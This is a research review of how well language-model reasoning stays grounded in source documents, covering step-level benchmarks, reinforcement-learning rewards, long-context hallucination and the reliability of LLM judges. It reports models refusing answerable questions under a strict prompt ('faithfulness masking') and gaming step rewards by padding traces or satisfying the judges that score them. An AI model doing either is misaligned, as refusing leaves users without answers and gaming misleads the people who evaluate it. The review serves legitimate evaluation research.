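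The selection of the test set also makes the comparison between judges somewhat unfair. Each step gets one of two labels, so whenever the three labelling judges disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. Pham and colleagues then tested the two Qwen judges and a Gemma 4 model on traces picked for those disagreements. Gemini and GPT did not have this disadvantage, so Gemini-3.1-Pro's four-point lead over the best open model on detection may partly reflect how the traces were selected.

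Without the list of error categories, Gemma-4-31B's detection score fell by 8.7 points, to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell by 5.9 points. The annotators learned the same list before they started, so it may help partly by telling the judge what the annotators count as an error. That is still useful to a developer who has a clear standard in mind.

Judging one step at a time hurt Gemma's error detection and slightly helped Qwen's. The effect on how well the models named errors was even less consistent. Gemma's naming score rose from 58.9 to 70.2 on multi-hop questions but fell from 58.1 to 48.7 on logic questions. Models trained on GRACE detected errors slightly better when they judged all the steps at once.

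Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges with and without the correct answer. Having the answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but nearly all of the improvement in detection came from traces with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained an error, the detection rate changed by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030. So there is no evidence that the answer helped judges find the errors that an answer check misses.

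A program that compared only the final answer with the answer key would have scored 0.888 on the same traces, higher than the average judge, but would have caught none of those 24 errors. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a judge has checked the reasoning.

Judges given a wrong answer key miss errors that they would otherwise catch. Yeadon and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and told seven judges that the wrong answer was correct. The share of traces that the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 177 cases, the judges had pinpointed the first error without any key, but with the false key they passed 98 of these as free of errors. Pham and colleagues didn't show their judges the answer, but their human annotators saw it on screen. If people are also more lenient towards steps that lead to a right answer, the annotators may have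 missed some ungrounded steps, which would make the 49.5% too low.

All of GRACE's scores are for short sources. The median source was 1,562 words for multi-hop questions and 128 for logic questions, well below the roughly 12,000 words at which long context begins.

### Training on answers alone

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several traces for a question and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, a trace that reaches the right answer through invented steps gets the same reward as one without them. Training can therefore reinforce invented steps unless the reward also depends on checking the steps.

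Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with each of two rewards. One reward scored only the answer, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. The other added the share of steps that a separate checker judged to be grounded.

| Model size | Reward | Answers, logic | Answers, multi-hop | Grounding, Qwen judge | Grounding, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
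| 1.7B | Answers | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | Before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answers | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | Before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answers | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

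The results for the smallest model support the argument well. Answer-only training improved its answers but made its steps less grounded, and adding the step reward raised grounding above its original level. The results for the larger models support the argument less well. Answer-only training slightly improved grounding at 4B and slightly reduced it at 8B, and the step reward added only about a point at 4B.

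The grounding scores also have a circularity problem, because the checker that supplied the step reward learned from labels by Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 judges, and models from those two families then scored the results. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to satisfy those judges. A model can also raise its share of grounded steps without removing an ungrounded one. If the bridge trace restated the two opening dates as extra steps, its score would rise from four out of six to six out of eight. The answer scores are more convincing because they don't depend on any judge. They improved at every size, though by a modest 0.4 to 3.3 points over answer-only training.

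In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) found much larger gains on long documents. They trained models on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, split into numbered passages, and had the models name the relevant passages before answering. When the reward depended only on the answer, the models soon stopped getting better at finding the relevant passages.

Their explanation is mathematical. Let *p* be the probability that the model selects a needed passage, *δ* the most that this passage can add to the expected reward, and *E* the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make it useful. The learning signal for selecting the passage is then at most

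*p*(1 − *p*) × *δ* × Pr(*E*)

Suppose a question needs four passages, the model selects each with an independent probability of 0.1, and it is rewarded only when it selects all four. When it selects one correct passage, the chance that it also selects the other three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so it learns almost nothing from that correct choice. Rewarding each correct passage directly adds a learning signal that doesn't depend on the other three.

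Before this training, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.2 on RULER-QA, a test of multi-hop questions at up to 128,000 tokens. It scored 73.2 after answer-only training and 88.9 with the passage reward added. On LongBench v2, which uses realistic documents, the scores were 40.2, 39.8 and 46.5. Chen and colleagues also found that a reward for passages alone eventually made results worse, so the answer reward is still needed. Their method doesn't check the reasoning steps, so a model could be rewarded for naming the right passages and still write steps that those passages don't support.

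Evidence from maths problems also supports checking every step. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that reach the right answer by unsound steps. In some, the correct answer appears without explanation after a failed derivation. When the model had to answer those problems without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, against 63% for other kinds of unsound solution, which suggests that the model had often memorised the answer. Rewarding the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem cut these unexplained jumps by 71% and produced better results than rewarding answers alone.

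Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 puzzle tasks with an answer-only reward. Accuracy generally rose, but on 19 tasks the model's answer came to depend less on its reasoning trace, as measured by cutting the trace short and checking whether the answer changed. On 17 tasks, another model became less able to work out the answer from the trace alone. Adding rewards for both properties improved them without reducing accuracy. Yu and colleagues think the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning, so an answer-only reward did little to encourage useful steps. Questions about an unfamiliar document are probably different, because the model can't answer them without reading it.

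### Invented facts that models memorise

A model can also retain an ungrounded step after training on the trace that contains it. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with answer-only rewards on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and QuALITY. They collected false statements from traces with right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option. They measured how much more often the model chose that option after the training update than before it.

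The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. False statements from traces with wrong answers, which training discouraged, mostly showed no increase. These comparisons are good evidence that the reward caused the change. The models also became less likely to reject a false statement. When "None of the above" was an option, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the update.

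The average rise was under five points, but there was a lot of false material to learn from, since between about 27% and 55% of the sentences in traces with right answers contained a false fact, depending on the model and dataset. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because a rare right answer gets a larger reward relative to the model's other attempts.

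One limit of the study is that picking a false statement from a list isn't the same as producing it in conversation, although the models also became more likely to generate the statements when given the original question. Another is that GPT-4.1-mini identified the false statements, although a manual check of 200 from TriviaQA found that 98% were false. The most important limit for document reasoning is that the models had no source in their prompts. They had been trained on the QuALITY stories earlier but answered from memory. A model with the document in its prompt would probably invent less, and might memorise less of what it invented.

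Atmakuru and Goyal also found that models memorised false statements they had withdrawn later in the same trace about as strongly as ones they had let stand, with an average difference of 0.08 points. This makes it hard to design a step reward. A reader has little reason to object to the bicycle trace, since the model corrected its mistake. But in training, ignoring withdrawn claims could let the model memorise them, while penalising every false statement could discourage it from trying out ideas and rejecting the bad ones. The step reward that Pham and colleagues used penalises the mistake in the bicycle trace as heavily as one the model never noticed.

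## Whether reasoning stays grounded as the source gets longer

Pham and colleagues labelled steps only for short sources, and the share of ungrounded steps could be quite different for a 300-page contract.

Researchers disagree about how a longer source affects reasoning. Some think written reasoning is most useful when the input is long, because the model can look for scattered passages one at a time and write down what it finds before combining it. Others think a long input makes the model more likely to miss passages, mix up people or things that the source distinguishes, and fill gaps from memory.

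Reasoning can help more on longer sources even though accuracy falls as sources get longer. For example, a model might answer 80% of questions correctly on short sources and 50% on long ones without reasoning, and 82% and 56% with it. The gain from reasoning triples, from two points to six, but accuracy with reasoning still falls by 26 points. These figures don't measure whether the reasoning steps were grounded in the source.

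### Reasoning as a way to gather evidence

*Chain-of-Thought Matters* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning on 449 multiple-choice questions, with inputs of about 10,000 to 128,000 tokens. Of these, 216 were about one or more real documents, and 41 required the model to learn a task from many examples in its prompt. The other 192 were artificial. Half of those required the model to find one planted fact, and half required it to combine three.

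The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added for the five larger models.

| Length of input | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 tokens | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 32,000 to 96,000 | +9.9 | +5.0 | +9.3 | +5.5 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Over 96,000 | +9.0 | +6.7 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +6.2 | +5.8 |

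The average benefit of reasoning rises after 32,000 tokens and then levels off, with a lot of variation between models, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with length. The longest group had only 89 questions, so a gain of 5.8 points is about five questions per model. The groups may also differ in their mix of tasks, since the tasks with many examples averaged 76,000 tokens and the document questions less than 50,000. Reasoning didn't help with finding a single planted fact, and two smaller models showed no consistent gain. All seven models date from 2024.

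These scores cover only the answers. Zhu and colleagues also assessed the reasoning, but only to choose training data. They had two small models write 30 traces per question and mark the passages they quoted from the source. They kept traces with the right answer and quotes that matched the source exactly. An LLM that was not shown the source then scored the remaining traces for coherence, conciseness and reliance on the quotes instead of memory.

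Exact matching reliably catches invented quotations and takes little compute, but it doesn't test what the model infers from real ones. A bridge trace could quote both opening dates correctly and then conclude that Birch replaced Alder. The LLM might flag that inference, but it couldn't check whether another passage mentioned a replacement. The training sources were also all between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens long, so these checks can't show how grounding changes with length.

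Studies of newer models give the gathering view some support. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 and found that turning on a "thinking" mode improved results by 15.4% on questions that link several facts, compared with 8.0% on counting questions. Results were less consistent in *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026), which asked questions about long scientific papers and used an LLM judge to score the responses out of 5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3's score from 3.49 to 3.61 and barely changed ChatGPT-5's, but lowered Gemini 3's from 3.99 to 3.79.

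*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) helps to explain how reasoning can help and still get worse with length. Models had to count up to 20 planted items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, thinking raised accuracy from 13.3% to 73.3% in one comparison, but only from 33.3% to 43.3% in another. If a model finds *N* items one at a time, and each search fails independently with probability *γ*, the chance of a correct count is about

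(1 − *γ*)^*N*

With 20 items, a failure rate of 1% per item gives an accuracy of 82%, and a rate of 5% gives 36%. A small increase in this rate can therefore cancel much of the benefit of reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. In *LEAPS* (2026), raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped. Beyond 16,000, results levelled off, and on a chess task with 128,000 input tokens they got worse. Models may also reason less when the input is long. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context shortens reasoning traces. In one test, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before an unrelated problem.

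### Invented answers about long documents

In March 2026, Roig published *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, the largest study of LLMs inventing answers to questions about documents. It used 172 billion tokens. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Some questions asked about things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. Because the correct response was known in advance, a program could score the answers without an LLM judge, but it did not score any reasoning behind them.

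The table shows how often each model invented an answer to these trap questions, at the settings where it did so least often. The full study covered 35 open-weight models.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
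| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

Roig concludes that the rate of invented answers rises steeply as the source gets longer. The results at 200,000 tokens support this, since all 11 models tested at that length invented answers more often than at 32,000, by a median of 9.6 percentage points. The support is weaker at 128,000 tokens, where the median increase from 32,000 was 3.8 points and seven of the 26 models invented answers less often. The choice of model mattered more than length over this range, since rates at 32,000 tokens ran from 1.2% to 78.3%.

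A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about single documents correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. Longer sources reduced accuracy most on questions that required facts from several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on those questions fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, compared with a drop from 93% to 82% on questions about one document.

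The study gives good evidence that models invent more answers when the source is very long, but it can't show why. A model that gives a false date may have taken it from a similar entry in another document or made it up. Because the documents describe a fictional world, the study also can't test how often a model replaces what a real document says with something it learned in training.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted made-up facts about characters in Balzac's novels. They asked questions that the text answered directly, questions that required an inference, and questions that the text didn't answer. They tested each model with a standard prompt and a stricter one that included "Don't make it up." The table gives the percentage of correct responses when the input filled the model's context window, first with the standard prompt and then with the strict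 one.

| Model | Window in tokens | Stated facts | Inferences | Avoiding invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 87 |

Gemini found nearly every fact in a million tokens, so length alone doesn't make this task hard. The strict prompt seemed to make GPT-5 mini much more faithful, but its score was misleading because it also started refusing questions that the text answered. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that a model that refused every question would score 100% on faithfulness because it would invent nothing. They call this "faithfulness masking".

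Step-level scores have the same problem. A trace made up entirely of plans would have no ungrounded steps under the formal definition. A groundedness score for a long document is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the relevant evidence the trace includes.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also argue that scattering facts across a text causes failures beyond the known difficulty of finding material in the middle. Their evidence here is weaker. GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when most were near the beginning and end, and none when they were clustered in the middle, which looks more like an effect of position. Claude Haiku's results support the claim better, since the model got at most 20% of inferences right even with facts near the ends. But each arrangement had only one quiz per prompt, so a single refusal to answer could produce a score of zero. The prompts also told the models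 not to explain their answers, so there were no reasoning steps to score.

### How the evidence is arranged

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, have stronger evidence about scattered facts. In October 2026 they published a set of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measure how widely the evidence is spread as follows. Let *L* be the length of the context, *S* the number of tokens of evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first relevant passage to the end of the last. Then

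dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Suppose the two bridge dates are in separate 100-token passages of a 100,000-token history. If the passages are within the same 1,000 tokens, dispersion is (1,000 − 200) / (100,000 − 200), or 0.008. If they are 80,000 tokens apart, it is about 0.80. The measure is somewhat crude because it depends only on the two outermost passages and the total amount of evidence, so nine passages close together and one far away can score the same as ten spread evenly.

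Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. For all four, accuracy fell sharply as the source got longer when the evidence was widely spread, but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. This helps explain why some studies find a large effect of length and others find very little.

The separate effects were small, however. Qin and colleagues estimated how much the score would fall if a question moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its task on one property and the others stayed the same. The drop was 1.7 percentage points for length, 2.1 for the share of the context that was evidence, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.6 for the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another. Questions with moderately high values on the last three were harder than those with an extreme value on only one. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but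 Qin and colleagues scored only the final answers. They did not test the larger models they mention with windows of up to a million tokens, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 481 tasks that use evidence already scattered through real documents. It covers 214 incident reports and literary works, some longer than a million tokens. The researchers looked for connected facts in each document, then wrote a question about them. They rejected questions that a model could answer from one clue or without the document, and kept fewer than one in seven candidates.

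One task concerns two characters in a very long novel who are wrongly blamed because of missing communication. Jack seems to disobey his father-figure's orders, but his aunt had burned the letter forbidding him to sail. Mamie seems to be unmarried until her husband returns with their marriage certificate. The evidence about Jack appears about 9% of the way through the text, and the evidence about Mamie appears more than 80% of the way through. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained how the two cases differ and scored 96.7 out of 100. GPT-5.1 missed most of Mamie's story and scored 45.7. Qwen3.7-Plus merged the burned letters, the proof of marriage and some misdirected wartime letters into one general misunderstanding and scored 36.7.

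Of the 18 systems tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, at 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. The table shows average scores by question type for all 18 systems, and for the top six on the shortest and longest of the main length groups.

| What the answer requires | All 18 systems | Top six, up to 128,000 tokens | Top six, 724,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
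| Finding what meets several scattered conditions | 70 | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Comparing two cases | 61 | 91.1 | 71.3 |
| Following a chain of facts | 53–54 | 82.7 | 72.0 |
| Combining the causes of an event | 53–54 | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Putting events in order | 53–54 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Inferring a hidden explanation | 53–54 | 88.6 | 70.8 |
| Working out what would have happened otherwise | 49 | 82.4 | 62.2 |

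The last type is probably hardest because the model has to keep the real events separate from the imagined ones. The averages for all 18 systems also partly reflect context window size, since at least one system received no credit for sources too long for its window.

Length had a less regular effect. With the seven question types weighted equally, the top six systems average 85 on sources of up to 128,000 tokens and 70 on sources between 128,000 and 181,000. Scores do not decline steadily after that. They average 61 between 512,000 and 724,000 tokens but 71 in the longest group. Each group uses different documents and has only 8 to 16 tasks of each type, so some of this variation is likely due to chance. In a statistical breakdown of the scores, differences between models explained about 19% of the variation, while length explained about 3% beyond the other factors.

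Three LLM judges graded the final answers against a list of required facts and relations, without seeing the source or scoring a reasoning trace. This grading is more informative than multiple choice, but an answer can include the required facts and also an invented one. Chen and colleagues also gave one judge the relevant passages in a check of 124 answers. The average score rose by 3.6 points, but 6% of the answers lost 20 points or more. They interpret these large drops as a sign that the answers seemed plausible but contradicted the evidence or invented something.

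### Studies that come close to scoring steps

As of early December 2026, no published set of human labels appears to exist for the individual steps of free-form reasoning over sources longer than 16,000 tokens. Researchers have measured whether reasoning stays grounded mostly by checking models' answers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) criticizes several long-context benchmarks for relying on answers in this way, and proposes making the model also return the lines of the input that support its answer.

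*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to labelling steps. The benchmark has 1,124 questions on 273 documents, which average 51 pages and about 24,600 tokens of text. Before answering, the model must list the relevant pages, mark the relevant areas on them and state the facts it found there. Human annotators did the same, and LLM judges compared the model's areas, facts and answers with theirs.

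Even when GPT-5.4 answered correctly, it gave a complete chain of evidence only 29% of the time, the highest share of any model tested. That figure probably understates how well grounded the answers were, because a chain can also fail when the model marks the wrong part of the right page. The share of stated facts that agreed with the human evidence is more relevant here, and it was 59.4% for GPT-5.4 and 77.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models tested. These figures are worrying for fairly strong models, although filling in a required list of facts is different from reasoning freely.

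Feng and colleagues also tested whether the problem was finding the evidence or reading it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right pages raised its accuracy by only 4.1 points, but giving it the right facts as well brought accuracy to 92.0%. Many errors came from misread tables, charts and scanned text, so this result may not apply to plain text. Accuracy also fell when the relevant pages were further apart, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' findings.

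Results on the scientific papers in BRIDGE suggest that responses may be less grounded when the evidence extends further into a document. Xiang and colleagues' judge gave ChatGPT-5's responses 4.88 out of 5 for matching the evidence when all of it was on the first two pages, and 4.12 when it extended to pages 11 to 20. But the judge scored whole responses, and the questions about later pages may have been harder for other reasons.

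Two other projects check smaller units but don't label steps against the source. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) scores details that models extract from regulations of up to 64,000 tokens. One of its examples changes "shall" to "should", which turns a legal duty into advice. The models tested are older ones, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes a judge that compares each sub-step with a reference solution. Such a judge could reject a grounded step because the reference solution takes a different route to the answer.

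Answer accuracy is an unreliable measure of whether reasoning steps are grounded. A model that overlooks a passage can write a fully grounded trace and still get the answer wrong, while a trace with ungrounded steps can end in the right answer, as in the GRACE results. The fall in accuracy on long sources is good evidence that models make more mistakes of some kind, but the share of ungrounded steps could have risen a lot or hardly at all.

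## The case that LLM judges are too unreliable for the task

LLM judges would do most of the measuring of how many steps in long traces are ungrounded. Their counts are useful only if the judges rarely pass ungrounded steps and rarely flag grounded ones.

### The C2-Faith tests

For *C2-Faith* (March 2026), Mittal and Arike planted an error in each of 450 solutions to competition maths problems. People had already marked every step as correct, and the typical solution had 13 steps. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

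Three judges then took two tests. In the first, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and named the first faulty step or answered that there was none. The judges also took both tests on the unaltered solutions to measure their false alarm rates.

| Judge | Single steps: bad ones caught | Single steps: good ones flagged | Whole solutions: exact bad step found | Whole solutions: flawless ones flagged |
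|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most bad steps, but it also flagged almost three in ten good ones. When given whole solutions, the judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered ones, but also in about half of those labelled flawless. Some of the errors reported in the second group may be real faults that the human labellers missed, but probably not many.

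When the judges did report an error in an altered solution, they named a step within two steps of the altered one 76% to 81% of the time. That would help a person who will read the passage anyway, but a program that deletes or rewrites the named step would often change the wrong one. The judges also tended to name a step before the altered one. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

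A third test measured whether judges notice missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a typical 13-step solution lost six steps, but average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3.

GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, wrote the reference ratings for this test, although it saw the deleted steps when it rated the solutions. Its average reference rating at 70% deletion was 2.2, so it is unclear how much the judges overrated the solutions. But the judges' insensitivity doesn't depend on the reference, since deleting six steps from a typical solution instead of one lowered each judge's average rating by less than a point. This matters for documents too, because a grounded trace can still omit a crucial passage.

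These figures may not apply directly to documents. In maths, the judge has to work out whether a step follows, while a judge of grounding can often look for a matching sentence, which is probably easier when the source is short. But the altered steps that o4-mini missed had fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, and steps about documents are mostly prose. Mittal and Arike also used only one prompt per task, and all three judges date from 2025.

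### How many flags are right

Precision falls when bad steps are rare, as in the earlier scoring example. Suppose o4-mini checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are ungrounded, with the same error rates that it had on single maths steps:

- It flags 92% of the 50 ungrounded steps, or 46.
- It flags 10.4% of the 950 grounded steps, or about 99.
- Its precision is therefore 46 out of 145, or about 32%.

With DeepSeek-V3.1's error rates, only 14% of flags would be correct. If 16% of the steps were ungrounded, as Pham and colleagues found for the best model in GRACE, 63% of o4-mini's flags would be correct. So if a judge's error rates stay the same, its flags will become less reliable as the models it checks improve.

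Precision can be low on real traces too. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 long reasoning traces. GPT-5 found 66% of the faulty sentences, with a precision of 43%. With a different prompt, adapted from one for judging whole sections, the same model found 4%, with a precision of 5%. The sample is small, and these figures don't measure grounding because the faults were errors of fact and logic. But the gap between the two prompts shows that it is risky to treat one judge score as a fixed property of a model.

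At o4-mini's false alarm rate of 10.4%, a sound 30-step trace would get 3.1 false flags on average. If errors are independent, only about 4% of such traces (0.896³⁰) would get none.

The errors are probably not independent, because a judge that wrongly rejects an early step is likely to reject later steps that build on it. In the most extreme case, it would flag every step in 10.4% of sound traces and none in the rest. The average would still be 3.1 false flags per trace and precision still 32%, but most sound traces would pass.

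The whole-solution test in *C2-Faith* suggests that judges' errors partly cluster. If errors were independent, o4-mini would flag about 76% of flawless 13-step solutions and DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag 99%. They actually flagged 40% and 49%. The comparison is rough because judging a whole solution is a different task from judging one step. If errors do cluster, a developer who discards every flagged trace loses fewer good ones than the 96% figure implies. But a person who sees five flags in one trace may take them as five pieces of evidence when they all come from one mistake by the judge.

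How much low precision matters depends on how the flags are used. In the example above, someone who reads only the 145 flagged steps finds 46 of the 50 errors while reading less than 15% of the material. Of the 855 steps that the judge passes, only four are ungrounded. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for their own checker, which they designed to flag too much. The checker found 80% of the faulty sentences at a precision of 31%, and they reason that checking a short list of suspects is easier than searching a whole trace for a missed error. A judge with these error rates can therefore be useful for deciding what a person should read, but it is much less suitable for rejecting traces automatically.

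A developer who only needs the overall rate of ungrounded steps can also correct for the judge's errors. The judge in the example flags 14.5% of steps when the true rate is 5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general result, which is that a raw count of verdicts is biased unless the judge is perfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For flags, it is

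true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.1448 − 0.104) / (0.92 − 0.104), or 5%. The developer has to estimate the two error rates from steps that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this labelled set.

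The correction works only if the labelled steps resemble the new ones. If the false alarm rate on new documents was 12% and the developer assumed 10.4%, the estimate would be 6.9% instead of 5%. The formula also doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

Judges can also err towards accepting wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whole answers and found that 60% to 65% of the best three judges' errors were of this kind. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge will err in the same direction as the last one.

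### Judges that reason before they decide

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that letting a judge reason before its verdict improves accuracy but can make the judge worse when false alarms have to be rare.

One of their two tasks is close to a grounding check. The judge reads a question, a passage and an answer, and decides whether the passage supports everything in the answer. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "FAIL". A developer who wants fewer false alarms can raise the score required to flag an answer as unsupported, until the judge flags only 1% of the supported answers.

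The table shows results without reasoning, then with it. The two Lynx models had special training for this task.

| Judge | Accuracy | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.4% → 85.0% | 51.3% → 35.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| K2-Think | 83.1% → 85.7% | 54.4% → 53.3% | 69.6% → 68.2% |
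| Lynx-8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 59.0% → 60.5% |
| Lynx-70B | 76.4% → 86.5% | 56.0% → 52.7% | 69.1% → 68.5% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of all five judges but lowered their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, though only slightly for K2-Think. At a 5% false-alarm rate, reasoning made little difference to detection.

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. Without reasoning, a judge's scores are more spread out, and it is often less certain about the cases it gets wrong. Reasoning pushes most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In an example from their other task, detecting unsafe text, a judge gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold high enough to remove a false alarm like that would also remove most of the correct flags.

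The averages don't show how much results vary between datasets. On questions about Covid research, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection rate from 26.6% to 70.6% at a 1% false-alarm rate. On financial filings, reasoning raised accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate remained poor, rising only from 10.2% to 15.8%. At a 15% false-alarm rate, detection on the same filings rose from 29.6% to 92.0%. For questions that need calculation, like those about the filings, reasoning may therefore be well worth using if someone can review the extra flags.

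Averaging the scores from the two modes mostly solves the problem. For QwQ-32B, the average matched or beat the better mode on both accuracy and detection at a 1% false alarm rate. But averaging requires access to the judge's probabilities, and asking the judge to state its confidence as a number worked much worse. On the safety task, QwQ-32B's average detection at a 1% false alarm rate was 30.6% with probabilities and no reasoning, but at most 15.5% with stated confidence.

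A strict threshold only partly solves the base-rate problem. If QwQ-32B's rates without reasoning carried over to the 1,000 steps above, it would catch 26 of the 50 ungrounded steps and raise about 10 false alarms. Precision would rise to 73%, but the judge would miss almost half of the ungrounded steps.

### Judges swayed by fluent reasoning

An LLM judge has to read a reasoning trace to check whether it is grounded, and a well-written trace may sway its verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (April 2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* by having judges assess whether an answer was correct, with and without the reasoning behind it.

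Only 23.2% of the answers to one set of factual questions were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of all the answers when it saw them alone, and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Stronger judges accepted fewer answers when they saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and its verdicts became more accurate because it used errors in the reasoning to reject wrong answers.

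But all of the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model than the one that wrote the traces above. Tu and colleagues think its reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong. This is worrying for anyone checking the best current models, because their mistakes are presumably at least as well written.

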